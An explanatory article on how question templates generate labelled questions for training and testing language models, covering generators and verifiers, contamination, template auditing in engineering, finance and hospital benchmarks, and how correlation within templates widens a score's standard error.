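# Question templates for training and testing AI models: how they work and what their scores measure

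## What is a question template, and how does it produce unlimited labelled questions?

A question template is a question with blanks in it, together with rules for filling the blanks and a procedure that computes the answer. A computer that follows the rules can write out thousands of finished questions, each with its correct answer attached. Researchers use such questions both to train language models and to test them. (A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. That ability lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation.)

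Training and testing both need questions with known answers, which people are slow to write. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) compares questions collected from people with questions generated by programs. Questions from people vary more in language and in kind, but are hard to collect and check at scale. A program can supply far more of them, at a chosen difficulty and with better guarantees that the answers are right. The paper's programs covered most of a school mathematics curriculum up to age 16 and produced two million training questions of each type.

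Other researchers make templates from existing questions. GSM8K is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. It contains more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates that anyone can use to generate new versions.

### One template, taken apart

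One of the hundred is about cooking. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print it in full. Lightly reworded, it runs:

> {NAME} can peel {N1} {FOOD} a minute and can saute {N2} {FOOD} in {T} minutes. How much time does she need to peel and saute {TOTAL} {FOOD}?

Each name in braces marks a slot, which the computer fills with a new value every time it makes a question. The template lists the values each slot may take.

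| Slot | Allowed values | How many |
|---|---|---|
| NAME | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and other women's names | as many as the author lists |
| FOOD | shrimps, onions, clams and others | as many as the author lists |
| N1, items peeled per minute | 4, 5, 6, up to 15 | 12 |
| N2, items per batch in the pan | 20, 25, 30, up to 50 | 7 |
| T, minutes per batch | 5, 6, 7, up to 20 | 16 |
| TOTAL, items to prepare | 60, 70, 80, up to 200 | 15 |

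Two constraints go with the table. A constraint is a condition that the slot values must satisfy for the question to be valid, and here N1 must divide TOTAL exactly, and so must N2. The answer, in minutes, is

TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T

which is the peeling time plus the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch.

Suppose the slots are filled with Claire, shrimps, N1 = 6, N2 = 30, T = 10 and TOTAL = 60. Peeling takes 60 / 6 = 10 minutes. The shrimps make 60 / 30 = 2 batches, which take 2 × 10 = 20 minutes in the pan, so the answer is 30 minutes. This question and its answer are one instance of the template. The program that draws the values and writes instances is the generator, and the program that checks whether a model's answer is correct is the verifier. For templates like this one, Mondorf and colleagues used a very simple verifier that checks whether the last number in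 the model's response equals the computed answer.

The requirement that N1 divide TOTAL only keeps the peeling time a whole number of minutes, and the formula would be correct without it. The formula does need N2 to divide TOTAL, because a partly filled pan takes as long as a full one. For example, a cook with 110 shrimps and a pan that takes 30 needs four batches, which take 40 minutes at 10 minutes each, but the formula counts 3.67 batches and gives 36.7 minutes.

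Other conditions are implicit in the wording. The sentence calls the cook "she", so the names have to match. The list of foods includes clams, which nobody peels, so some questions read oddly even though the arithmetic still works. The formula also assumes that the cook peels everything before she starts to saute. If Claire peeled the second batch while the first was in the pan, she would finish her 60 shrimps in 25 minutes, but a model that gave this answer would be marked wrong. The label is therefore correct under the template author's reading of the question, and the computer applies that reading to every instance, even if it is a poor one.

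### How many questions one template holds

The ranges allow 12 × 7 × 16 × 15 = 20,160 combinations of numbers, but only 2,096 of them, about one in ten, satisfy the constraints. The constraints don't involve T, so this count is the number of valid combinations of N1, N2 and TOTAL multiplied by the 16 possible values of T.

| TOTAL | Values of N1 that divide it | Values of N2 that divide it | Valid pairs |
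|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 20, 30 | 12 |
| 70 | 5, 7, 10, 14 | 35 | 4 |
| 80 | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 20, 40 | 8 |
| 90 | 5, 6, 9, 10, 15 | 30, 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4, 5, 10 | 20, 25, 50 | 9 |
| 110 | 5, 10, 11 | none | 0 |
| 120 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 20, 30, 40 | 21 |
| 130 | 5, 10, 13 | none | 0 |
| 140 | 4, 5, 7, 10, 14 | 20, 35 | 10 |
| 150 | 5, 6, 10, 15 | 25, 30, 50 | 12 |
| 160 | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 20, 40 | 8 |
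| 170 | 5, 10 | none | 0 |
| 180 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 | 20, 30, 45 | 21 |
| 190 | 5, 10 | none | 0 |
| 200 | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 20, 25, 40, 50 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 131, and 131 × 16 = 2,096.

The template lists totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 as allowed, but they can never occur. The cook also never peels 11 or 13 items a minute, because those rates divide only the totals 110 and 130. If the generator picks evenly among the valid combinations, almost a third of questions have a total of 120 or 180, and in 41 per cent the cook peels 5 or 10 items a minute. The template's author added the constraints to keep the answers right, but they also determine which questions a model sees most often.

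The order in which the generator draws the values also affects the mix of questions, even if the text, ranges, constraints and formula stay the same. If it picks TOTAL first, with each of the eleven possible totals equally likely, and then picks values of N1 and N2 that fit, a total of 120 comes up 9 per cent of the time instead of 16.

This template can produce only a limited number of questions. Twenty names and ten foods would raise the count to 419,200 instances, but these would contain only 2,096 different calculations, with answers between 14 and 250 minutes. Ten thousand random instances would cover more than 99 per cent of those calculations.

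Saxton and colleagues used far larger families of questions. They wanted test questions that had almost certainly not appeared in training, so they built each generator to give any particular test question a probability of at most one in 100 million. With two million training questions of each type, at most 2 per cent of the test questions could then have appeared in training. The one-in-100-million limit requires each generator to be able to produce at least 100 million different questions.

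Random values tend to give useless questions. A pair of linear equations with random coefficients rarely has whole-number solutions, and a product of random fractions is zero if any of them is zero. So for most question types, the generator chose the answer first and worked backwards to a question that has it, which avoided discarding nine draws out of ten.

### The formal definition

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a set of 40 generators for competition-style mathematics, give a compact definition. A template τ defines a family of instances

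P(τ) = { x(τ, θ) : θ ∈ Θ(τ) }

Here θ stands for one complete choice of slot values, Θ(τ) for the set of all permitted choices, and x(τ, θ) for the resulting question. For the cooking template, θ is a list such as (Claire, shrimps, 6, 30, 10, 60), and Θ(τ) contains the lists that satisfy both constraints. Labelling the questions also requires a function a(θ) that computes the answer. As the example of the two drawing orders shows, a generator also needs a probability for each θ, which the definition does not specify.

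Sun and colleagues give each template a complexity measure δ, which assigns every θ a positive whole number so that instances can be ordered from easy to hard. One of their templates asks how many paths cross a grid from corner to corner, moving only right or up and avoiding blocked cells. Its complexity is the size of the grid. For finding the rank of a matrix, the complexity is the size of the matrix, and for distributing letters among containers, it is the number of letters. A setting like these, which makes a template's instances harder, is called a difficulty parameter. The cooking template has no obvious difficulty parameter. Larger values make the arithmetic a little harder, but every instance takes the same two divisions, one multiplication and one addition.

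### Words, numbers and the path to the answer

Filling a slot can change a question in three ways, and the meaning of a score on templated questions depends on which change occurs.

Some slots, such as NAME and FOOD, change only the words of a question, so the answer is the same whatever they contain. The phrasing of the whole question can vary too. *ProtStructQA* (2026), a benchmark about protein structure, has 31 templates, most of which come in dozens of phrasings, including terse versions, questions, commands and the idiom of structural biologists. For given parameter values, every phrasing leads to the same program and therefore to the same answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence also leaves the answer unchanged. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of the last batch are rather small. He still has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted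 the five.

Other slots, such as N1, N2, T and TOTAL, change the numbers but not the method. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which presents grade-school problems in several languages, varies only names and numbers because that makes the templates easier to translate. Its templates cover 248 of 250 English questions. The other two have no digits to replace.

A third kind of parameter changes the steps needed to reach the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues show this with the price of a phone call. At $0.60 a minute, a 60-minute call costs $36. If an added clause lowers the price to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the call costs $6 + $25 = $31. If another lowers it to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A last clause takes 25 per cent off any bill above $10, which brings the cost to $18. Each clause adds a step, so a solver who had memorised the first calculation would fail the rest.

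Sun and colleagues chose parameters that change the reasoning a question requires. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates the structure of the question itself. Its program samples a formal description of a counting problem with a chosen number of objects, conditions and steps. It uses sentence templates only to put this description into English, and a separate solver computes the answer.

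The second and third kinds are easy to confuse, because changing a plain number can change the solution path. If the length of the phone call is a slot, an 8-minute call never reaches the cheaper rate, so one step disappears. The cooking template avoids this only because its constraints rule out a partly filled pan, the one case in which the solver would have to round up. Sometimes a variable switches the path explicitly. Mondorf and colleagues noticed that some engineering templates in another collection, *EngTrace*, had a two-valued variable that decided whether the question asked for the greatest load a rod can bear for a given stretch or the stretch that a given load produces. They split such cases into separate templates, which is sensible if "the same template" is supposed to mean "the same method".

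### Training, testing and what can go wrong between them

Developers train a language model in stages, and they mostly use templates after the first. One later stage is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that its answers become more like them. Templates suit fine-tuning well because the author can also write the worked solution with slots in it, so every question comes with its reasoning written out.

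Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The model tries a question, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts that scored well more likely. A template with its generator and verifier provides both the questions and the scores that this training needs, and the combination is usually called an environment.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes test scores too high, as seeing an exam paper beforehand does. It can be deliberate but, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers refine language models, it comes most often from training text collected off the web. The book also counts as contamination a subtler case, in which the training data keep the words of a maths problem but change its numbers. Training on some instances of the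 cooking template and testing on others does exactly this.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats contamination through a known template as a separate category. Keeping a test set secret protects against leaks of particular questions, but does not help when, in the paper's words, "the item is new, but the template is not". One remedy the paper lists is to generate fresh questions and compare the score on these with the score on the originals. This can detect a model that saw the original questions in training, but not one that trained on the generator, because that model will do well on both sets.

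Even without a leak, the questions in a test may differ from the questions people later ask. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of questions a model is trained or tested on and the mix it receives elsewhere. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) writes the most common form as P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X), meaning that the probability of a given input X differs between the two mixes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes a change in which questions appear, p(x), from a change in which answer is right for a given question, p(y|x).

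Both apply to the cooking template. Real cooks do not choose quantities that divide evenly, so their questions will differ from the template's. The right answer also differs for a cook who peels while the pan is busy, because she wants to hear 25 minutes.

### Four grades of newness

When someone reports that a model did well on "new" questions, the word can mean at least four things.

The weakest is a *new instance*, which uses the same template and ranges as in training but values that did not occur there. For the cooking template, this might be Sarah, onions, N1 = 8, N2 = 40, T = 7 and TOTAL = 160. Saxton and colleagues call these interpolation tests. Their limit of one in 100 million is a way of making sure that the instances are new, which would be hard with a family of only 2,096 calculations.

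The next kind of test uses a *new parameter range*. The template is the same, but the values lie outside the range used in training, such as 3,000 onions at 50 a minute. Saxton and colleagues call these extrapolation tests, and theirs use larger numbers, more numbers or more operations chained together. Sun and colleagues set an exact cutoff on the complexity measure, train on instances at or below it and test on those above. For example, a model might practise counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form, then be tested on a dodecagon. It should fail if it learned only what answers look like at one size, but it has at least a chance if it learned the method.

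A *new template*, also known as a held-out template, is one that contributed no instances to training. When Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned a model, they divided their data by template, using 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning the procedure and 15 per cent for the final test, so that no test question shared a template with a training question. New templates vary widely in how much they differ from the training templates. A template about a joiner who sands N1 boards an hour and varnishes N2 boards in T hours is new by this definition but has the same formula as the cooking template. The phone call template needs a different calculation. Sun and colleagues also build cases in between, where a model trains separately on finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and is then tested on finding the common factor of two polynomials. A reader cannot know from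 the term "held-out template" alone which of these a test contained.

The last grade is a *natural question*, one that a person wrote for a real purpose or exam without using a template. Saxton and colleagues thought it implausible that a model trained on their data would do well in an actual school exam, because their generated questions and answers varied so little in wording. Natural questions differ from generated ones in more than wording. Someone with a kitchen full of shrimps might ask, "There are 110 of these to get through before eight and the pan holds about thirty, so when should we start?" The cooking template can never produce that total, the last batch will not fill the pan, the message gives no peeling rate, and the answer needed is a time of day.

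## Who writes the templates, and how are they checked?

Educational testers were writing question templates decades before anyone used them to test language models. Exam boards need a steady supply of new questions because pupils who have taken a test tell others what was in it.

In 1968 Wells Hively and two colleagues described arithmetic tests built from templates, which they called item forms ("item" is the testers' word for a question). A form for subtraction might be (10 + a) − b, where a and b are digits from 1 to 9 and a is smaller than b. This form produces exactly 36 problems, from 11 − 2 to 18 − 9. Hively wanted the forms to define all the problems a pupil was supposed to be able to solve. A test could then be a random sample of those problems, and the pupil's score would estimate how many of them she could solve. Scores on templated questions still rest on this reasoning.

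In a 1969 book, John Bormuth proposed grammatical rules for turning the sentences of a teaching text into questions, so that "The heart pumps blood" might become "What pumps blood?" He wanted to remove the writer's personal judgement from question writing.

This work grew into a field called automatic item generation, and Mark Gierl and Thomas Haladyna edited a 2012 book under that name. A subject specialist writes a template, called an "item model", and a program fills it in. Testers distinguish the features that change a question's difficulty, called radicals, from surface details, called incidentals. The cook's name in the cooking template is an incidental, and the number of price changes in the phone call question is a radical. Testers also try the generated questions on people. In 2018, Susan Embretson and Neal Kingston did this with a generator for mathematics questions and found that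 questions with the same structure had predictable statistical properties. AI researchers adopted the templates but seldom try the generated questions on people.

Early AI datasets built this way kept to simple subjects, so programmers could write the templates without outside help. For bAbI (2015), Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook simulated a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The simulation records where everyone is, which provides the answers to questions such as "Where is Mary?" Saxton and colleagues published their school mathematics questions in 2019. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software with fill-in sentences. A tester might write "I didn't love the {THING}" and check that a program for detecting opinions classifies every version as negative.

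### What an expert contributes

Harder subjects need an author who knows which numbers make sense together. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, present 150 templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering. Engineers wrote them by hand, as short Python programs, from standard textbooks and handbooks. One template asks for the peak flow of storm water from a piece of land:

Q = C × i × A / 360

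C is the runoff coefficient (roughly the share of the rain that runs off), i is the rainfall intensity in millimetres per hour, and A is the area in hectares. The 360 converts the units, because a millimetre of rain per hour on one hectare is 10 cubic metres per hour, or 1/360 of a cubic metre per second.

The program works through the following steps.

1. It picks a type of land use and draws C from the range that an American drainage manual gives for it.
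2. It draws an area of up to 20 hectares. The smallest permitted area depends on C, so that at least some of the permitted rainfall intensities will produce a reasonable flow.
3. It draws an intensity of up to 90 millimetres per hour, but at least 43.2 / (C × A), which keeps the flow at or above 0.12 cubic metres per second.
4. It computes Q and writes both the question and the worked solution from the same variables.

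With C = 0.30, A = 12 and i = 60, the answer is 0.60 cubic metres per second. The program also chooses at random between land with one use and land with two, in which case the solver must first average the coefficients by area. If half of the 12 hectares has a coefficient of 0.90 and the rest stays at 0.30, the average is 0.60 and the flow doubles to 1.20.

Other templates in the collection use different safeguards. When a question involves a material, the program takes all its properties from one row of a table, so it never combines the stiffness of one metal with the density of another. For a template about a thin film of liquid running down a wall, the program redraws the values until the flow is slow and smooth enough for the formula to apply. In templates about queues, customers always arrive more slowly than the staff can serve them, because otherwise the queue would grow forever.

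The program computes the question and solution together, so it also has every intermediate value and can check a model's working as well as its final answer.

*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of template for finance, but its experts came in later. A language model helped to draft the 290 templates, five for each of 58 topics. The team then corrected recurring faults in the drafts. Some questions left out a number that the solver needed, some mixed currencies or the financial conventions of different countries, and some asked for two answers at once. Ten finance experts, seven of them graduate students and three working in the industry, reviewed the corrected templates. Mondorf and colleagues still rechecked the 100 templates they reused in their own study, making sure that each asked for a single number and narrowing some of the value ranges.

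Experts also decided what to ask in the hospital benchmark *EHRSQL*. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a South Korean university hospital what they would want to look up in patient records if they could ask a smart speaker. The 222 valid respondents were doctors, nurses and administrators. The researchers merged duplicates and added variants to produce 230 templates, such as "Has patient {patient_id} received any procedure [time_filter_global]?" The second slot takes a phrase like "last year" or "since 2104". Of the 230 templates, 56 are deliberately unanswerable from the database, and a good system should decline to answer them.

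For the answerable templates, the answer is a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Four graduate students spent five months writing these queries for two public databases of American patients. One person wrote each query and another reviewed it.

Asking the staff changed the content. About 93 per cent of the queries in *EHRSQL* refer to a time, compared with 27 per cent in MIMICSQL, an earlier dataset whose questions came from researchers' own rules. A physician also rated each template's importance as high, medium or low. Lee and colleagues drew four or five test questions for an ordinary template, twice as many for one rated medium and three times as many for one rated high. The generator for the cooking template, by contrast, produces totals of 120 and 180 more often only because those numbers have many divisors.

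### How researchers check templates

The authors of a template based on an existing question have a useful reference point, because they already know one correct answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues made five checks on the templates of *GSM-Symbolic*:

- None of the original question's values remains in the template's text.
- The original values satisfy all the constraints.
- The original values, put through the formula, reproduce the original answer.
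- A person reads ten random instances of each template.
- After all the models have taken the test, a person looks again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

Automated checks alone would miss some ordinary mistakes. Suppose someone writes the cooking template from a question with 60 shrimps, a peeling rate of 6, batches of 30 and 10 minutes per batch, sees that 60 shrimps make two batches, and types the formula as TOTAL / N1 + 2 × T. The original values satisfy the constraints and give the original answer of 30 minutes. A search for leftover values finds nothing, because 2 was never a value in the question. But the formula is right only when TOTAL is twice N2, which is true of 22 of the 131 valid combinations of N1, N2 and TOTAL. The other 83 per cent of instances have wrong answers. Anyone who worked through ten instances would almost certainly notice.

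The last check on the list would also catch this mistake, because competent models would all give answers that differ from the label. The check is weaker when the models make the same mistake as the author. If they interpret a vague sentence the same way he did, their answers match his label and nobody looks at the question again.

The engineering templates had no original answers to compare against, so Gull and colleagues used a longer procedure. They ran each template 500 times and had a program recompute every printed calculation from the numbers beside it. All 150 templates passed. Three language models then scored each template for physical plausibility, correct mathematics and clarity. The models flagged 24 templates, which the team revised. On a second pass, 147 of the 150 were acceptable.

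Finally, three engineers from each branch reviewed its 30 templates. They had to solve one instance of each by hand before the software showed them the official solution. Gull and colleagues had also planted four faulty templates in each branch, and every engineer rejected all four. But the planted faults were all wrong numbers, such as an incorrect constant or a reversed sign, so the result is little evidence of whether the engineers would notice a question that leaves out an assumption.

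In their first round, a majority of the engineers rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the language models had passed. It took six rounds for all three engineers in each branch to approve every template. One late objection was that a question described compressing organic compounds at temperatures high enough to decompose them. The arithmetic in such a question can be correct, so a program that recomputes the calculations won't find the problem.

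### One mistake, many wrong answers

If a person writes 100 templates, makes a mistake in one and generates 50 questions from each, the dataset contains 50 wrong labels that all have the same mistake. Statisticians call such errors correlated. Writing the 5,000 questions separately and getting 1 per cent of the answers wrong would also produce about 50 wrong labels, but they would be scattered over many subjects and wrong in different ways.

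If an error in a template is copied into 50 training questions, it teaches a model a consistent wrong method, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out. If the error is in a test, a model that solves every problem correctly loses the marks for all of that template's questions, and a model that makes the same mistake as the template's author gains them.

In one audit, the experts marked 29 of the 290 finance templates, or 10 per cent, as incorrect and then corrected them.

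| Problem found by the experts | Templates |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units or rounding handled wrongly | 12 |
| Unclear variable names or comments | 9 |
| Wrong financial formula | 5 |
| Mistake in the arithmetic or logic | 3 |
| Failure on extreme values | 2 |

The counts add up to 31 because some templates had more than one problem. Unclear names do not necessarily affect the answer. Excluding templates with only that problem, at least 20, about 7 per cent, had a fault that could affect it.

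The engineering audit found almost the same rate, 15 of 147, or about 10 per cent. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because engineers wrote one set and a language model drafted much of the other, the reviewers used different criteria, and both teams had fixed some faults before the experts began. Still, neither expert authors nor a round of automated checks brought the rate close to zero. The finance rate may also be too low, because only one expert read each of 270 templates. All ten experts read the other 20 to agree on standards.

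A template that Xie and colleagues print in their paper shows that a rounding error can survive such a review. The question asks for the total compound interest on an account that receives an initial investment and another deposit some years later. The program divides the annual rate by the number of compounding periods per year and rounds the result to four decimal places before using it, although the question doesn't tell the solver to round. At 3.05 per cent a year, compounded monthly, the true monthly rate is about 0.002542, but the program uses 0.0025. For $5,000 invested for seven years, with another $1,000 added after three years, it therefore gives the interest as $1,294.10 instead of the correct $1,317.92.

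Rounding changes the rate in a little over half of this template's instances, usually by less than in this example. Xie and colleagues accept any answer within 5 per cent of the label, so a model that calculates properly still gets the mark. It would lose the mark under the tolerance in *EngTrace*, which is 0.2 per cent for an answer like this. The rounding follows the finance team's own rule that calculations should match the figures shown in the solution, and a program that only checks whether each printed line follows from the one before would accept it.

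Some errors of this kind come from the data rather than the formula. One of the two databases behind *EHRSQL* does not record when a procedure took place, so Lee and colleagues set the time of every procedure to the moment the patient left hospital. One template asks which drug a patient was prescribed after a given procedure. Under this assumption, drugs given on the ward in the days after an operation do not count. The researchers state the assumption, but a model that answers according to normal hospital practice, without being told of this convention, will get such questions wrong.

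Mistakes that affect every instance are fairly easy to find, because one careful reading is enough, but those that affect only some instances are harder. If a template goes wrong in one instance out of 100, a person who reads ten instances has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. A program that checks 500 instances has a 99 per cent chance, if it can recognise the mistake. The more careful projects use both, because people are better at judging whether a question makes sense and programs are better at finding rare failures.

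### Templates written by language models

Writing templates takes experts a long time, but language models can write them too. In *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, Zhang (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 7,473 templates for grade-school mathematics, then generated 1,000 problems from each, or about 7.5 million in total. GSM8K also has 7,473 training questions, which suggests that each template was based on one of them.

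Zhang describes every problem as verified, but this means only that the solution program finished without an error and produced a result. The check catches broken code but not a program that solves a different problem from the one in the text. One of the paper's own problems can be read in at least three ways, and a program for any of them would pass. Emily has 15 apples, "buys 3 times more apples" and gives away 5. The official answer is 55, which assumes that she buys 3 × 15 = 45. If "3 times more" means 15 plus three times 15, she buys 60 and is left with 70. If it means that she ends up with three times as many as before, she has 40 after giving 5 away.

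If one in ten of these templates had a fault, as in the finance audit, and the fault affected every instance, about 747,000 problems would have wrong answers. That rate is only an illustration, since finance is a harder subject and Zhang's templates came from an older model. An auditor could cover every template by reading one problem from each, which would be 7,473 problems, or a thousandth of the dataset. The same number of problems drawn at random would miss about 37 per cent of the templates.

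Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tried having leading language models build environments for reinforcement learning, but decided against it and built all 400 by hand. They found it hard, without human involvement, to keep the questions unambiguous, to make the generators produce valid and varied problems, and to write verifiers that handle the many ways a model may phrase an answer.

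The models were especially poor at finding problems that are much easier to check than to solve, as experts do. To make a Sudoku puzzle, for example, a program can fill in a complete grid and blank out some cells. The verifier then only has to check that the rows, columns and blocks follow the rules, so nobody needs to write a program that solves Sudoku. For an integration problem, a program can invent a function and differentiate it, and the task is to recover the original. Zeng and colleagues call their attempt preliminary and report no failure rate, and models have improved since.

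*ReSyn* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A language model writes both the generator and the verifier as code, and a second model screens them. Training on these environments raised scores on two sets of reasoning puzzles, BBH and the harder BBEH, by 14 and 27 per cent. These are relative gains, so a rise of 27 per cent would take a score of 20 to about 25. They show that model-written environments can be good enough for training, which is a lower standard than testing requires. Training can succeed even if some environments are faulty, as long as most reward correct answers, but each faulty template in a test distorts the score directly.

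In the newer systems, most of the effort goes into checking. In *AutoEnv* (2025), which generates small game-like worlds, programming agents write the code, run it and revise it in response to error messages until it works or they run out of attempts. The system then discards worlds that crash, checks that the goal can be reached in each generated level, and tests reliability by running two agents based on different models. *AutoGym* (2026) fixes a valid solution before it writes the task. It argues that when a model writes a task in one go, the right answer has to be worked out afterwards, either by people, which is expensive, or by a language model acting as judge, which has biases of its own. It also reports that tasks written in one go often looked hard because of their convoluted wording, but a model about as capable as the one that wrote them could solve them.

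*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured the effect of checking on imitation websites where agents practise tasks such as filling in forms. When a language model built the sites without further checks, only 48.6 per cent of the tasks could be completed. The training procedure treats an agent's failure on an impossible task like any other failure. Rule-based checks removed simple structural faults but missed broken steps in the middle of a task, and a single review by a language model also left many of these in place. Agents that trained on more thoroughly verified sites learned faster and succeeded more often on new sites.

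A website has many more parts that can break than a word problem does, so the figure does not apply to arithmetic templates, but the standard for correctness is much the same. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, requires that a task can be carried out, that it has a valid solution and that the verifier rewards the right outcome. A program can test the first requirement by running the task. To test the other two, someone has to know what the question means, and running the code could not settle that in the apples example.

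## How many templates does a reliable score need?

Instances of one template share a solution method, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. A model that doesn't multiply the pan time by the number of batches will fail nearly every instance of the cooking template, and the fiftieth failure adds little to the evidence from the first few. The test set that Mirzadeh and colleagues generated has 100 templates with 50 instances each, so its 5,000 questions provide fewer than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model.

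The usual measure of a score's precision is its standard error, which is roughly how far the score would move if someone repeated the test with fresh questions. For n independent questions and a model that answers a share p of them correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 80 per cent of 5,000 questions correctly and the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it would run from 78.9 to 81.1 per cent. That is much too narrow if answers within a template are correlated.

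### The design effect

Suppose a model always solves 64 of the 100 templates, solves another 32 half the time and never solves the other 4. Its accuracy is 80 per cent. If it gets one instance of a template right, its chance of solving another is 90 per cent. If it gets the first wrong, its chance is 40 per cent.

The correlation ρ (rho) between two instances of the same template measures this dependence. It is 0 if the result on one instance tells nothing about the result on another, and 1 if the results always agree. If p_t is the model's chance of solving an instance of template t, then

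ρ = Var(p_t) / (p(1 − p))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. In the example the variance of p_t is 0.08 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so ρ = 0.5.

To see what this does to the standard error, score each answer 1 or 0, so that a single score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of the average of m scores from one template has two parts: m variances, and a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives

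Var(template average) = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Averaging over k independently chosen templates divides this variance by k. If all km questions were independent, the variance would be σ² / (km), so the correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is km divided by the design effect.

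With 50 instances per template and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 questions therefore give about as much information as 196 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.9 points instead of 0.6. The confidence interval widens to about 74 to 86 per cent.

Generating more questions hardly helps, as these figures for 100 templates, 80 per cent accuracy and ρ = 0.5 show.

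| Instances per template | Questions | Effective sample size | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 199.8 | 2.8 |

The effective sample size can also be written k / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m). As m grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the effective sample size approaches k / ρ, here 200, but never exceeds it. Only more templates can raise that limit. If the same 5,000 questions came from 1,000 templates with five instances each, they would be equivalent to 1,667 independent questions, and the standard error would be 1.0.

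Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner would either solve every version of a question with different names or fail them all. For such a test-taker ρ is 1, and 5,000 questions from 100 templates give a score exactly as precise as 100 independent questions would.

### How strong the correlation is

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report results for individual templates, but their main table is enough to estimate ρ. They divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one instance of every template, and reported how much each model's score varied from set to set. Gemma2-9b, a small model from Google, averaged 79.1 per cent. If all its answers had been independent with the same chance of success, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, because the model tended to do well on the same templates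 in every set. The ratio of the actual variance to the expected variance estimates 1 − ρ, so ρ is about 0.46.

The same calculation gives 0.54 for Meta's Llama3-8b and 0.28 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The values for all the models in the table run from about 0.2 to 0.6, mostly between 0.35 and 0.55, though with only 50 sets each estimate could easily be off by 0.1. Desi Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that scores varied less between sets than they would if the answers were independent, and suggested correlation within templates as the likely reason.

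Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a related effect on models from Anthropic, his employer. On MGSM, which has 250 grade-school math problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the correlation between translations raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This implies a ρ of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test, RACE-H. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and ρ may be different for newer ones that solve almost every question.

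A plausible range of 0.3 to 0.5 is enough for planning. For a model that scores about 80 per cent, with ten instances per template, the required numbers are as follows.

| Desired standard error | Independent questions needed | Templates if ρ = 0.3 | Templates if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 178 | 66 | 98 |
| 2 points | 400 | 148 | 220 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 592 | 880 |

With ρ = 0.5, the 150 engineering templates in *EngTrace* would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and the 290 finance templates in *FinChain* would give 1.7.

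### Fixed templates and random templates

These calculations assume that the researcher wants to know how the model would do on other templates of the same kind. If she only cares about the 100 templates in the test, a repeat of the test would use the same templates and change only the instances. The standard error is then √(σ²(1 − ρ) / (km)), which is 0.4 points in the example, and she can make it as small as she likes by adding instances.

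In statistical terms, the first calculation treats the templates as random and the second treats them as fixed. The score of 80 per cent therefore has a standard error of 2.9 as an estimate of the skill the templates are meant to represent and 0.4 as an estimate of performance on these particular templates, and the naive figure of 0.6 is wrong for both.

Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about words in general without checking whether their results would hold for words they hadn't tested. A researcher might, for example, test volunteers on 20 nouns and 20 verbs, check that the result would probably hold for other volunteers, and then announce a finding about all nouns and verbs. If a few of her nouns happened to be unusually easy, the finding might hold only for the words she tested.

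NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

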